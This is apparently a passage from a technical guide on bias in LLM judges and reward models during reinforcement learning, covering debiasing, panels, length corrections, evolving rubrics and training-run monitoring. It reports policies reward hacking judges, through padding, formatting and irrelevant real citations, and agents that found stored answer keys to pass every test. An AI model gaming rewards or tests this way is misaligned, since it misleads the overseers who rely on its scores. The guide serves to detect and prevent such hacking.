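Most of the improvement comes from the new pairs. When the researchers added them to the Qwen reward model's training but kept its older loss function, the share of lost verdicts fell from 33.3% to 14.4%. The comparison between judges is less fair to OffsetBias, because its judge learned only by imitation, without reinforcement learning.

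The method also lowered the three graders' accuracy on JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers, by 2.6 to 4.0 points compared with ordinary training. When the judge's training data contained as many new pairs as original ones, instead of one for every four, its score on RMB, a general preference benchmark, dropped from 60.7% to 53.2%. The additional pairs did not reduce the number of verdicts it lost.

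In the same table, all three graders did 5 to 6.5 points better on the altered pairs than on the originals after the new training. A grader that ignored style should do about equally well on both. In most of the altered pairs, as in much of the training data, the worse answer has the feature, so the graders may have learned to treat it as a sign of a bad answer. The altered pairs may also have been easier, because the researchers kept only those on which Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right answer. Testing the graders on pairs where the better answer has the feature would distinguish the two explanations. Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models probably also learned to penalize the feature when they were retrained on one-sided pairs.

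### Making the cue useless

*Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) avoids this incentive by changing the proportions. The misleading cue supports the correct answer in half of the training cases and a wrong answer in the other half. The aim is for the model's output Y to depend on the question X and not on the cue B:

P(Y | X, B) = P(Y | X).

A judge that ignores the content and always votes against the answer with headings earns the full reward if the worse answer always has the headings. If the worse answer has them half the time, a judge that always votes against headings, or always for them, does no better than guessing.

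The paper applies the method to cues in the prompt, such as a claim that most people or an authority favour an option. A developer could extend it to formatting or length by giving the better answer the feature in half the pairs. Each kind of question would need this balance, or the judge could learn to favour headings on technical questions and penalise them on factual ones.

Even with perfectly balanced training pairs, a judge that can't tell which of two answers is better earns the same average reward by choosing based on headings as by guessing, so training doesn't discourage the habit. A small bias does the most damage under GRPO in these cases. The method should work best on pairs where the judge can find the better answer by reading carefully.

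In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter judge in stages. It first learned to follow written rubrics. It then learned from pairs of judgments on the same answers, with changes in order, length and formatting. In each pair, the preferred judgment came from a stronger teacher model and the rejected one from a weaker judge. In the last stage, GRPO rewarded the judge for pairwise verdicts that matched the reference scores of the individual answers.

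Agreement with human labels on one test set rose from 69.6% to 76.8%. The debiasing stage added about one point, since agreement reached 75.7% without it. The results don't measure any single bias before and after training, and a preference that the teacher model shares could remain after training.

The last stage tries to make a judge's single scores agree with its pairwise choices. A judge may score answer A higher when it grades each answer alone and still choose B when it sees both. The share of cases in which the two formats agreed rose only from 60.6% to 65.5%. An audit based on pairwise comparisons therefore only partly checks the single scores that a developer uses to train a policy.

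### Detectors and directions inside the judge

Developers can't retrain a closed commercial model, but they can add a second model to check its verdicts. *Judging the Judges* cites a 2025 detector by Haoyan Yang and colleagues that reasons about each judgment and looks for bias. The extra call adds cost, and the detector can only catch biases it has learned to recognise. It may also share the judge's preferences, and so would approve the verdicts that most need correcting.

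With an open model, the developer can change the judge's activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) reports that each type of biased input shifts these activations in a characteristic set of directions, more distinctly in the later layers. Shifting the activations of a clean input in those directions made the judge score it as though it contained the biasing cue, and shifting those of a biased input the opposite way restored fair scoring. A random shift of the same size had no effect, which is good evidence that the directions influence the score rather than just correlating with it.

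The same directions also helped predict the judge's failures on benchmarks that were not used to find them. A developer could use these predictions to flag answers for human review. Correcting the scores automatically is riskier, because the direction for length may also carry information about useful detail. Removing it would then make the judge worse at recognising thorough answers. Testing the corrected judge on the controlled pairs of equal detail and unequal length, and on pairs in which the longer answer is more complete, would show whether this happens.

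### What a panel averages out

A panel collects grades from several judges and averages them or takes a majority vote. If each judge's error has the same variance s², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, the error of the average of n judges has variance

s² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

The panel is therefore as precise as a smaller number of fully independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

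Ten judges with a correlation (ρ) of 0.21 count as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent judges. Three count as 2.1, and a hundred as only 4.6. The number can't exceed 1/ρ, about 4.8 here, however many judges the developer adds. Calling one model several times helps even less, since repeated calls average out its randomness but keep all its preferences.

A panel's effect on bias depends on whether its members share it. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, the Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 0.076 more support than the other three judges did. Averaging the four judges shrinks this extra support to 0.019. The other model families get similar extra support from their own judges, so little advantage remains for any of them.

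Averaging the scores of the five judges in Soumik's comparison affects two style biases differently. With the minimal prompt, their preferences for padding ranged from −0.12 to +0.44 and averaged +0.18, well below the scores of the most biased judges. All five preferred markdown, and their average of +0.53 is higher than the scores of Llama and GPT-4o. Including those two judges lowers the panel's average markdown bias, but a developer who switched from GPT-4o alone to the panel would increase that bias fivefold.

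A majority vote can make a panel's shared preference stronger than that of its typical member. On the 30 formatting pairs that people also judged, the five judges chose markdown 79% of the time on average. If their choices were otherwise independent, at least three of the five would choose it in about 95% of pairs, compared with 57% for human readers. This happens because voting suppresses random disagreement, some of which was limiting the bias. Correlated choices would make the increase smaller.

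Letting the judges discuss their verdicts does not solve this. *Judging the Judges* cites work by Ma and colleagues (2025), in which adding perspectives to multi-agent judging sometimes amplified a bias. A plausible reason is that judges who read each other's arguments no longer make independent errors, so one judge's persuasive mistake can convince the others. Yue and Vance's five-judge vote, which involved no discussion, also failed because the judges shared the same doubts.

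A bias can still affect a panel's reward even if only one judge has it. If one of five judges adds 0.1 for a friendly tone, the average rises by 0.02. When the answers in a group are otherwise equal, GRPO can scale that small difference back up, so averaging helps only when differences in quality, or noise in the grades, are larger than the remaining bias.

### Consensus as a standard

A developer without human labels can use the panel's consensus as the correct grade and adjust each judge towards it. This works well for quirks such as a preference for the judge's own model family, because the other members do not share them. But if the judges share a preference, adjusting them towards the consensus makes the less biased judges more biased.

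Suppose four judges on a panel favour compulsory voting by 0.5 standard deviations and a fifth has no tilt. The panel's average tilt is 0.4. If the developer shifts every judge to match the average, the fair judge gets a tilt of 0.4 too. If the developer instead gives more weight to judges that agree with the panel, the fair judge counts for less and the average moves towards 0.5. In both cases the judges seem more consistent, but the developer has lost the disagreement that could have revealed the bias.

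Training judges on a panel's majority verdicts can also strengthen a preference for mainstream arguments. One judge in *Argument Collapse* chose the common argument in 62% of comparisons between human-written essays. If five judges each did so 62% of the time and their choices were otherwise independent, the majority would pick the common argument in about 72% of pairs. Judges trained on those verdicts would learn the stronger preference. Some of the original preference may be justified, but majority voting increases it whether or not it is.

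Grades alone cannot show how much of a familiar argument's higher score is deserved. If every judge adds half a point for familiarity, the scores look the same as if familiar arguments really were half a point better. Soumik cites a 2026 method by Zhao and colleagues that models such shared influences when it combines verdicts, but any such method needs an assumption or outside evidence to tell influence from quality. Human-checked pairs provide that evidence. The developer can collect pairs in which the familiar answer is better and pairs in which it is worse, such as the ulcer answers that specialists have checked, and keep a correction only if the judges become more accurate on the second kind without becoming less accurate on the first.

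## Correcting the reward and watching the training run

Prompts, retraining and panels usually don't remove all of a judge's measurable bias. The developer can then correct the scores without changing the judge, by estimating how much of each score comes from an attribute such as length and subtracting that part before training.

### Subtracting the effect of length

The simplest correction is a regression. The developer has the judge score several answers to each of a few hundred questions and finds the slope b that best relates score to length among answers to the same question. Then

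corrected score = score − b × (length − average length).

Here is the calculation for a single question with four answers, although a real estimate of b would pool many questions.

| Answer | Words | Judge's score | Corrected score | Advantage before | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 0.50 | 0.62 | −1.34 | −0.45 |
| B | 300 | 0.70 | 0.74 | +0.45 | +1.34 |
| C | 400 | 0.60 | 0.56 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
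| D | 500 | 0.80 | 0.68 | +1.34 | +0.45 |

The slope is 0.08 per 100 words. Answer D is 150 words longer than average, so the correction lowers its reward by 0.12, and GRPO then reinforces answer B most.

Whether that is an improvement depends on why D scored highest. Suppose longer answers to these questions are better by 0.05 per 100 words, because they include steps that the shorter ones omit, and the judge adds another 0.03 for length alone. The regression can't separate the two effects, so it removes all 0.08. The corrected reward is then biased against long answers by 0.05 per 100 words, and the policy learns to leave steps out. To avoid this, the developer can have qualified readers score the same answers and subtract only the difference between the judge's slope and the readers' slope, 0.08 − 0.05 = 0.03. The developer can also measure this figure more directly by having the judge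 score pairs of answers with equal detail but different lengths.

Longer answers can also be worse. In the mathematics data behind *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), long answers were less often correct, so the paper treated only part of the length trend in the scores as bias. It also measured how strongly a correction acts within a group of eight answers, by dividing the spread of the correction by the score gap between correct and incorrect answers. That gap was 0.256, so a correction with a spread of 0.064 within a group would have a strength of 0.25. During training, the policy's answers changed length in whichever direction the scores' remaining dependence on length rewarded.

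### Earlier corrections and a measurement problem

*CoLD* (2025) lists several older corrections for length. One subtracts a fixed penalty per unit of length. Others subtract the average reward of answers of similar length, or fit a curve instead of a straight line to the relationship between reward and length. In 2024, a length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares models' answers, applied the same idea to evaluation. It estimates what a model's win rate would be if both answers were equally long. Another approach from that period gives a reward model two outputs, called heads. One learns to follow length and the other to be independent of it, and reinforcement learning uses only the second.

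*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) uses a separate model to predict the reward from length. The reward model then minimises

loss = |correlation between its reward and the predicted reward| + preference loss.

The preference loss keeps the reward model in line with human choices. Training alternates between the two models every eight steps. If people prefer long answers for good reasons, the two terms conflict, and the method provides no way to tell which one is right.

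Many length corrections also use the wrong comparison. They remove the correlation between reward and length across all questions together, whereas GRPO compares answers to one question. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) applied a published curve-fitting correction to five reward models. On AlpacaEval questions, the average size of the pooled correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within single questions, however, the four strongest reward models now gave shorter answers higher rewards, and for three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before the correction. On grade-school mathematics, one reward model became 3.6 percentage points worse at picking a correct answer from a set of candidates.

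### Changing what the reward model responds to

A developer with access to a reward model's internal activations can remove a bias there instead of adjusting the score. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did this in *One Bias After Another* with mathematics answers, which can be padded without becoming wrong. For each question they had a concise correct answer (171 words on average), a padded correct one (477 words) and an incorrect one (184 words). An older reward model picked the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove length bias, picked the correct answer less often when it was padded, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one.

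The researchers averaged the activations for padded answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and scaled the result to a direction p of length one. They then replaced each activation h with

h − (p·h)p,

which removes the part of h that lies along p. Both sets of answers are correct, so the direction should mostly capture padding rather than quality. With directions fitted to AlpacaEval questions, the average within-question correlation between reward and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04. On mathematics, accuracy in picking the best of 64 answers rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

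The method did not work for sycophancy. The five reward models preferred a wrong answer suggested by the user 24% to 63% of the time, on questions they could otherwise judge correctly. Removing the direction for agreement also made them less likely to agree with users who were right.

Recent work describes such problems in causal terms. An attribute of an answer is causal if changing it changes the answer's true quality, and spurious if it is only correlated with quality in the data. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) distinguishes methods that weaken the influence of spurious attributes from methods that strengthen the influence of causal ones.

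*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains a reward model on pairs of answers that a language model has written to differ mainly in one causal attribute, such as accuracy. It also uses pairs labeled as ties, made by attaching two answers to an unrelated question so that neither is useful. These ties train a reward model that favors bullet points not to reward them when the content is irrelevant. The model could still reward bullet points in relevant answers, which the developer also needs to prevent.

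*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) instead splits the reward model's internal representation into causal and spurious factors and bases the reward on the causal ones. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects a finished reward model as it scores, using features such as counts of characters, line breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers. These counts are easy to compute and check, but someone still has to decide which attributes are spurious, because preference data alone can't show whether headings help readers.

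### When a corrected bias comes back as another

Correcting one bias can lead the policy to exploit a different one. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps, using a Skywork reward model and a penalty for every token. They tested three penalty strengths, including zero, with four random seeds each.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
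| Confidence the policy states in its answers | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well that confidence separates right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and a multiple-choice benchmark would have thought the penalty had worked. The researchers' explanation is that a length penalty discourages expressions of doubt, because they add words, while reward models already favour confident answers. Fein and colleagues found this preference in all five of their reward models. The result may exaggerate the danger, though, because the Skywork model was one of those that already undervalued long correct answers. An audit would have shown that it should not be given a length penalty.

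Lamparth and colleagues also proved that tests on a fixed set of answers can't rule out this failure. A correction can improve the policy, improve it while another bias grows, replace one bias with another, or remove something useful. The proof constructs four cases that differ only in the starting policy and have identical scores on the fixed answers, even when the auditor knows every answer's true quality. They also surveyed 30 published corrections, and none reported enough evidence to show that a bias had gone rather than moved.

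The remedy is to test the correction on answers from a policy trained with it. The developer does two short training runs, one with the correction and one without, and compares the answers' quality, length, stated confidence and sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with at least two different starting models. The comparison still covers only the biases that someone measures.

### Criteria that change during training

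The developer can update the rubric as the policy finds new weaknesses. Shao and colleagues did this for DR Tulu, whose citation reward was described in an earlier section.

1. Each question starts with a list of criteria, mostly written from search results, which stays in use throughout.
2. At each step, the policy writes several reports. The rubric writer, GPT-4.1, reads them together with the search results and the current criteria.
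3. It adds positive criteria for strengths that the list does not yet cover, and negative ones for faults such as copying sources word for word.
4. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scores each report on each criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1. The total is the weighted sum divided by the sum of the positive weights. A report that meets two positive criteria of weight 1 and shows a fault of weight −1 therefore gets (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5.
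5. The software deletes any added criterion on which all the reports score the same, ranks the rest by how widely the scores vary, and keeps a fixed number from the top.

To show how the method affects a learned trick, the researchers trained a policy on a single request, for a survey paper about retrieval-augmented generation (answering with the help of a search). Some of the policy's answers contained unrequested Python code. The rubric writer added a criterion against irrelevant code, and such answers became rarer than under a fixed rubric. One request is weak evidence that the method suppresses tricks in general.

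There is broader evidence that evolving the criteria improves scores. Without it, the average over three benchmarks was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened as training went on. The initial search also helps. In a separate comparison after 500 steps, training with fixed criteria scored 56.7 when the criteria were based on search results and 55.6 when they were written without search. Training with one general rubric for all questions scored 54.8, barely above the 54.7 before training. The method also worked with a weaker judge. With Qwen3-8B as both judge and rubric writer, the score after 1,000 steps was 58.3, compared with 59.6 with the GPT models and 53.9 before reinforcement learning.

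Step 5 keeps criteria that separate the answers, even if they don't separate good answers from bad ones, so a criterion on which the judge is erratic or biased could rank high. It also drops the criterion against a trick once the trick disappears, so the trick can return until the rubric writer notices it again. Because the criteria keep changing, a score of 0.7 late in the run does not mean the same as 0.7 at the start. Shao and colleagues found that the runs with the highest training reward were not always the best on outside benchmarks, so a developer who uses evolving criteria needs a separate measure of progress.

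### When the raters disagree

All these corrections assume that an answer has one true quality. On a disputed question, such as whether voting should be compulsory, raters may divide into groups that want different answers. Suppose 60 raters favour compulsory voting and 40 oppose it, and they grade three essays from 0 to 1.

| Essay | Average of the 60 | Average of the 40 | Average of all 100 | Lower of the two group averages |
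|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Argues against | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Sets out both cases | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The overall averages would be the same if all 100 people mildly preferred the essay in favour, so the split between the groups is not visible in them. A policy trained on the overall averages learns to argue for compulsory voting. If the reward is instead the lower of the two groups' averages, the policy learns to present the cases for and against.

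Training then exaggerates the majority's lead. If 60% of votes favour one kind of essay over another, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the policy starts by writing both kinds equally often, and the penalty β for moving away from the starting model is 0.1, it would end up writing the favoured kind 98% of the time.

Skobelev and colleagues cite a 2024 result that when raters apply different criteria, fitting one reward to their choices amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option a point for every other option it beats on each ballot. An essay's reward can therefore depend on which other essays were in the collection.

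A single average still has the advantages of needing no information about the raters and using all 100 grades. If grades within a group have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error is 0.032 for an average of 40 grades and 0.063 for an average of 10. Where disagreement comes mostly from carelessness, separating the raters into groups would only add noise. Averaging also seems better for facts that most raters know, because a reward based on the least satisfied group would let a few people who believe that vaccines cause autism push the policy towards hedging.

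Separate rewards for each group preserve the information that an average discards, and the developer can still combine them later. But someone has to choose the groups, and dividing them by party would hide differences by age or religion. A policy that learns to satisfy whichever group the user seems to belong to may tell everyone what they already believe. There is little direct evidence on how these options compare as training rewards. A cautious approach is to record each group's grades separately and reward accuracy and quality of argument. When the groups prefer opposite conclusions, the question would also state which side to argue, so that the policy gets no extra reward for choosing the majority's side.

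### What to watch during the run

Even a carefully corrected reward needs monitoring with more than one measure, because the policy's answers will soon differ from those in the audit and no single measure catches every failure.

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A second judge that never supplies the reward | Gains that only the training judge sees | Flaws that both judges share |
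| Human grades on a fresh sample of answers | Lost quality that every judge overlooks | Rare faults, and faults that take an expert or more time to find |
| Pass-rate drift | A judge that has become too lenient or strict for the current answers | Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections that cancel out |
| Length and format counts | Growth of a style habit, often early | Habits nobody thought to count, and whether the growth helps readers |
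| Refusal rate by kind of question | Subjects that the policy has stopped answering | Kinds of question that the auditor has not separated |
| Stance rate by topic | A shift towards one side | Slanted facts or weaker arguments when the stance stays the same |

The questions in the human sample should stay out of training, and the current policy should write new answers to them each time. Regrading old answers can show whether the judge has changed, but not how well it grades the policy's current answers. The sample also has to be large enough to measure drift usefully. If the judge and readers disagree on 20% of 200 answers, the measured drift is uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way.

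A developer learns more from counts by comparing high-scoring answers with the rest. In their experiments with planted biases, Wang and colleagues measured how often the favoured feature appeared among answers that scored at least 0.99. They averaged this rate over five steps and ignored steps with fewer than 20 such answers. A developer can make the same count without knowing how good any answer really is.

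Some failures come from the software around the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several from systems that automatically rewrote prompts to raise a score. One system replaced a judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped producing ratings, the software filled in a 3 out of 5 for every item, and the measured error against the reference ratings fell from 0.96 to 0.92. In another case, agents found stored answer keys and passed every test, although their true pass rate was 68%.

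Wahi now gives mechanical checks priority over the judge's grade, and raises a warning when the pass rate rises on training cases but not on held-out ones. He also includes canary cases, which no honest agent can pass. For a citation reward, a canary could be a request for three sources on a court case that does not exist, and full marks would trigger an alarm. Wahi's evidence comes from his own production systems, with 9 to 100 cases per test set and no reinforcement learning. However, missing grades and leaked answers could corrupt a training reward just as easily.

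### An agent that searches the training log

Wang and colleagues also built an agent to find the step at which reward hacking begins. It reads a log of questions, answers, scores and rubrics, but has no access to the clean reward or the planted bias. It compares early and late answers to form a hypothesis about what changed, measures how often the suspected feature appears at several steps, and narrows the search to where that frequency rises.

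The researchers tested it on the six runs in which hacking had occurred.

| Training questions and bias | Reference onset (range) | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, particular words | 116 (115–161) | 132 |
| VerInstruct, three-part layout | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 |
| HealthBench, friendly tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 |
| HealthBench, particular words | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
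| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 |

The agent's errors total 120 steps, 82 of them from the layout run. The layout habit spread slowly, so its onset is hard to define, and the agent's estimate lies within the range. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, had total errors of 198 to 420 steps, depending on the model it used. A simpler monitor that read a few answers at fixed steps, without comparing steps, missed three of the six runs, and access to the scores did not help it.

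The agent costs about five cents per run, which is cheap enough for routine use, but the test leaves out much of what a developer would need to know. All six runs contained hacking, so the test could not measure how often the agent raises false alarms. The agent also searched complete logs, including the steps after the habit had become obvious, so its accuracy does not show how early it would raise an alarm during a live run. Each run had one planted bias and used the same small policy. The agent sometimes found roughly the right step but misnamed the cause, as in the friendly-tone run, where it reported padding with commentary. A person should therefore read the answers around the suspected onset before changing the reward.

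### Start, correct or stop

Suppose a developer wants to train a model to answer questions about health and public policy. Before training starts, the developer audits the judge on the model's answers and gets these figures, which are invented for this example.

| Audit result | Decision |
|---|---|
| On close pairs, the judge agrees with qualified readers 74% of the time, and readers agree with each other 80% of the time | Good enough to start |
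| Headings add 0.04 more than readers think they deserve, and 40% of answers have them | Convert answers to plain text before grading |
| Scores rise by 0.08 per 100 words, readers' scores by 0.05 | Subtract 0.03 per 100 words |
| An invented reference adds 0.20, and 3% of answers contain one | Look up every reference and fail answers that contain an invented one |
| Essays for compulsory voting score 0.5 standard deviations higher | Assign the side in the question |
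| The judge rejects 60% of correct answers about withdrawn medicines and 8% of others | Leave these questions out until the judge improves |

The first row matters most. If the judge had agreed with readers on only 52% of close pairs, its scores would contain almost no information about quality. No correction could add that information, so the developer would need to find another judge. Because the judge agreed on 74%, the developer makes the corrections, repeats the audit, and compares a short run with the corrections to one without them. If quality holds up and no other bias grows, the full run can start. Readers then check 200 fresh answers every 100 steps.

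| Step | Judge's pass rate (%) | Readers' pass rate (%) | Drift (points) | Average words | Answers with a real but irrelevant reference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 50 | +2 | 310 | 3 |
| 100 | 63 | 60 | +3 | 330 | 4 |
| 200 | 72 | 62 | +10 | 420 | 15 |
| 300 | 80 | 58 | +22 | 560 | 31 |

At step 200, the rise in drift could be chance, since with samples of this size the change from step 100 is uncertain by about 9 points. The rise in irrelevant references, from 8 answers to 30, is much too large to be chance. The lookup blocked invented references, and the policy has learned to cite real ones that don't support its claims. The developer should pause at step 200, have the judge read each source beside the claim, and resume from step 100. By step 300 the case for stopping is clear, because readers pass fewer answers than at step 100.

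If another feature causes drift to rise again after the restart, a further patch may only lead the policy to exploit a different weakness in the judge, as happened when Lyu and colleagues patched their judges. The developer should then end the run, keep the last checkpoint at which the readers' pass rate was still rising, and replace the judge before training further.
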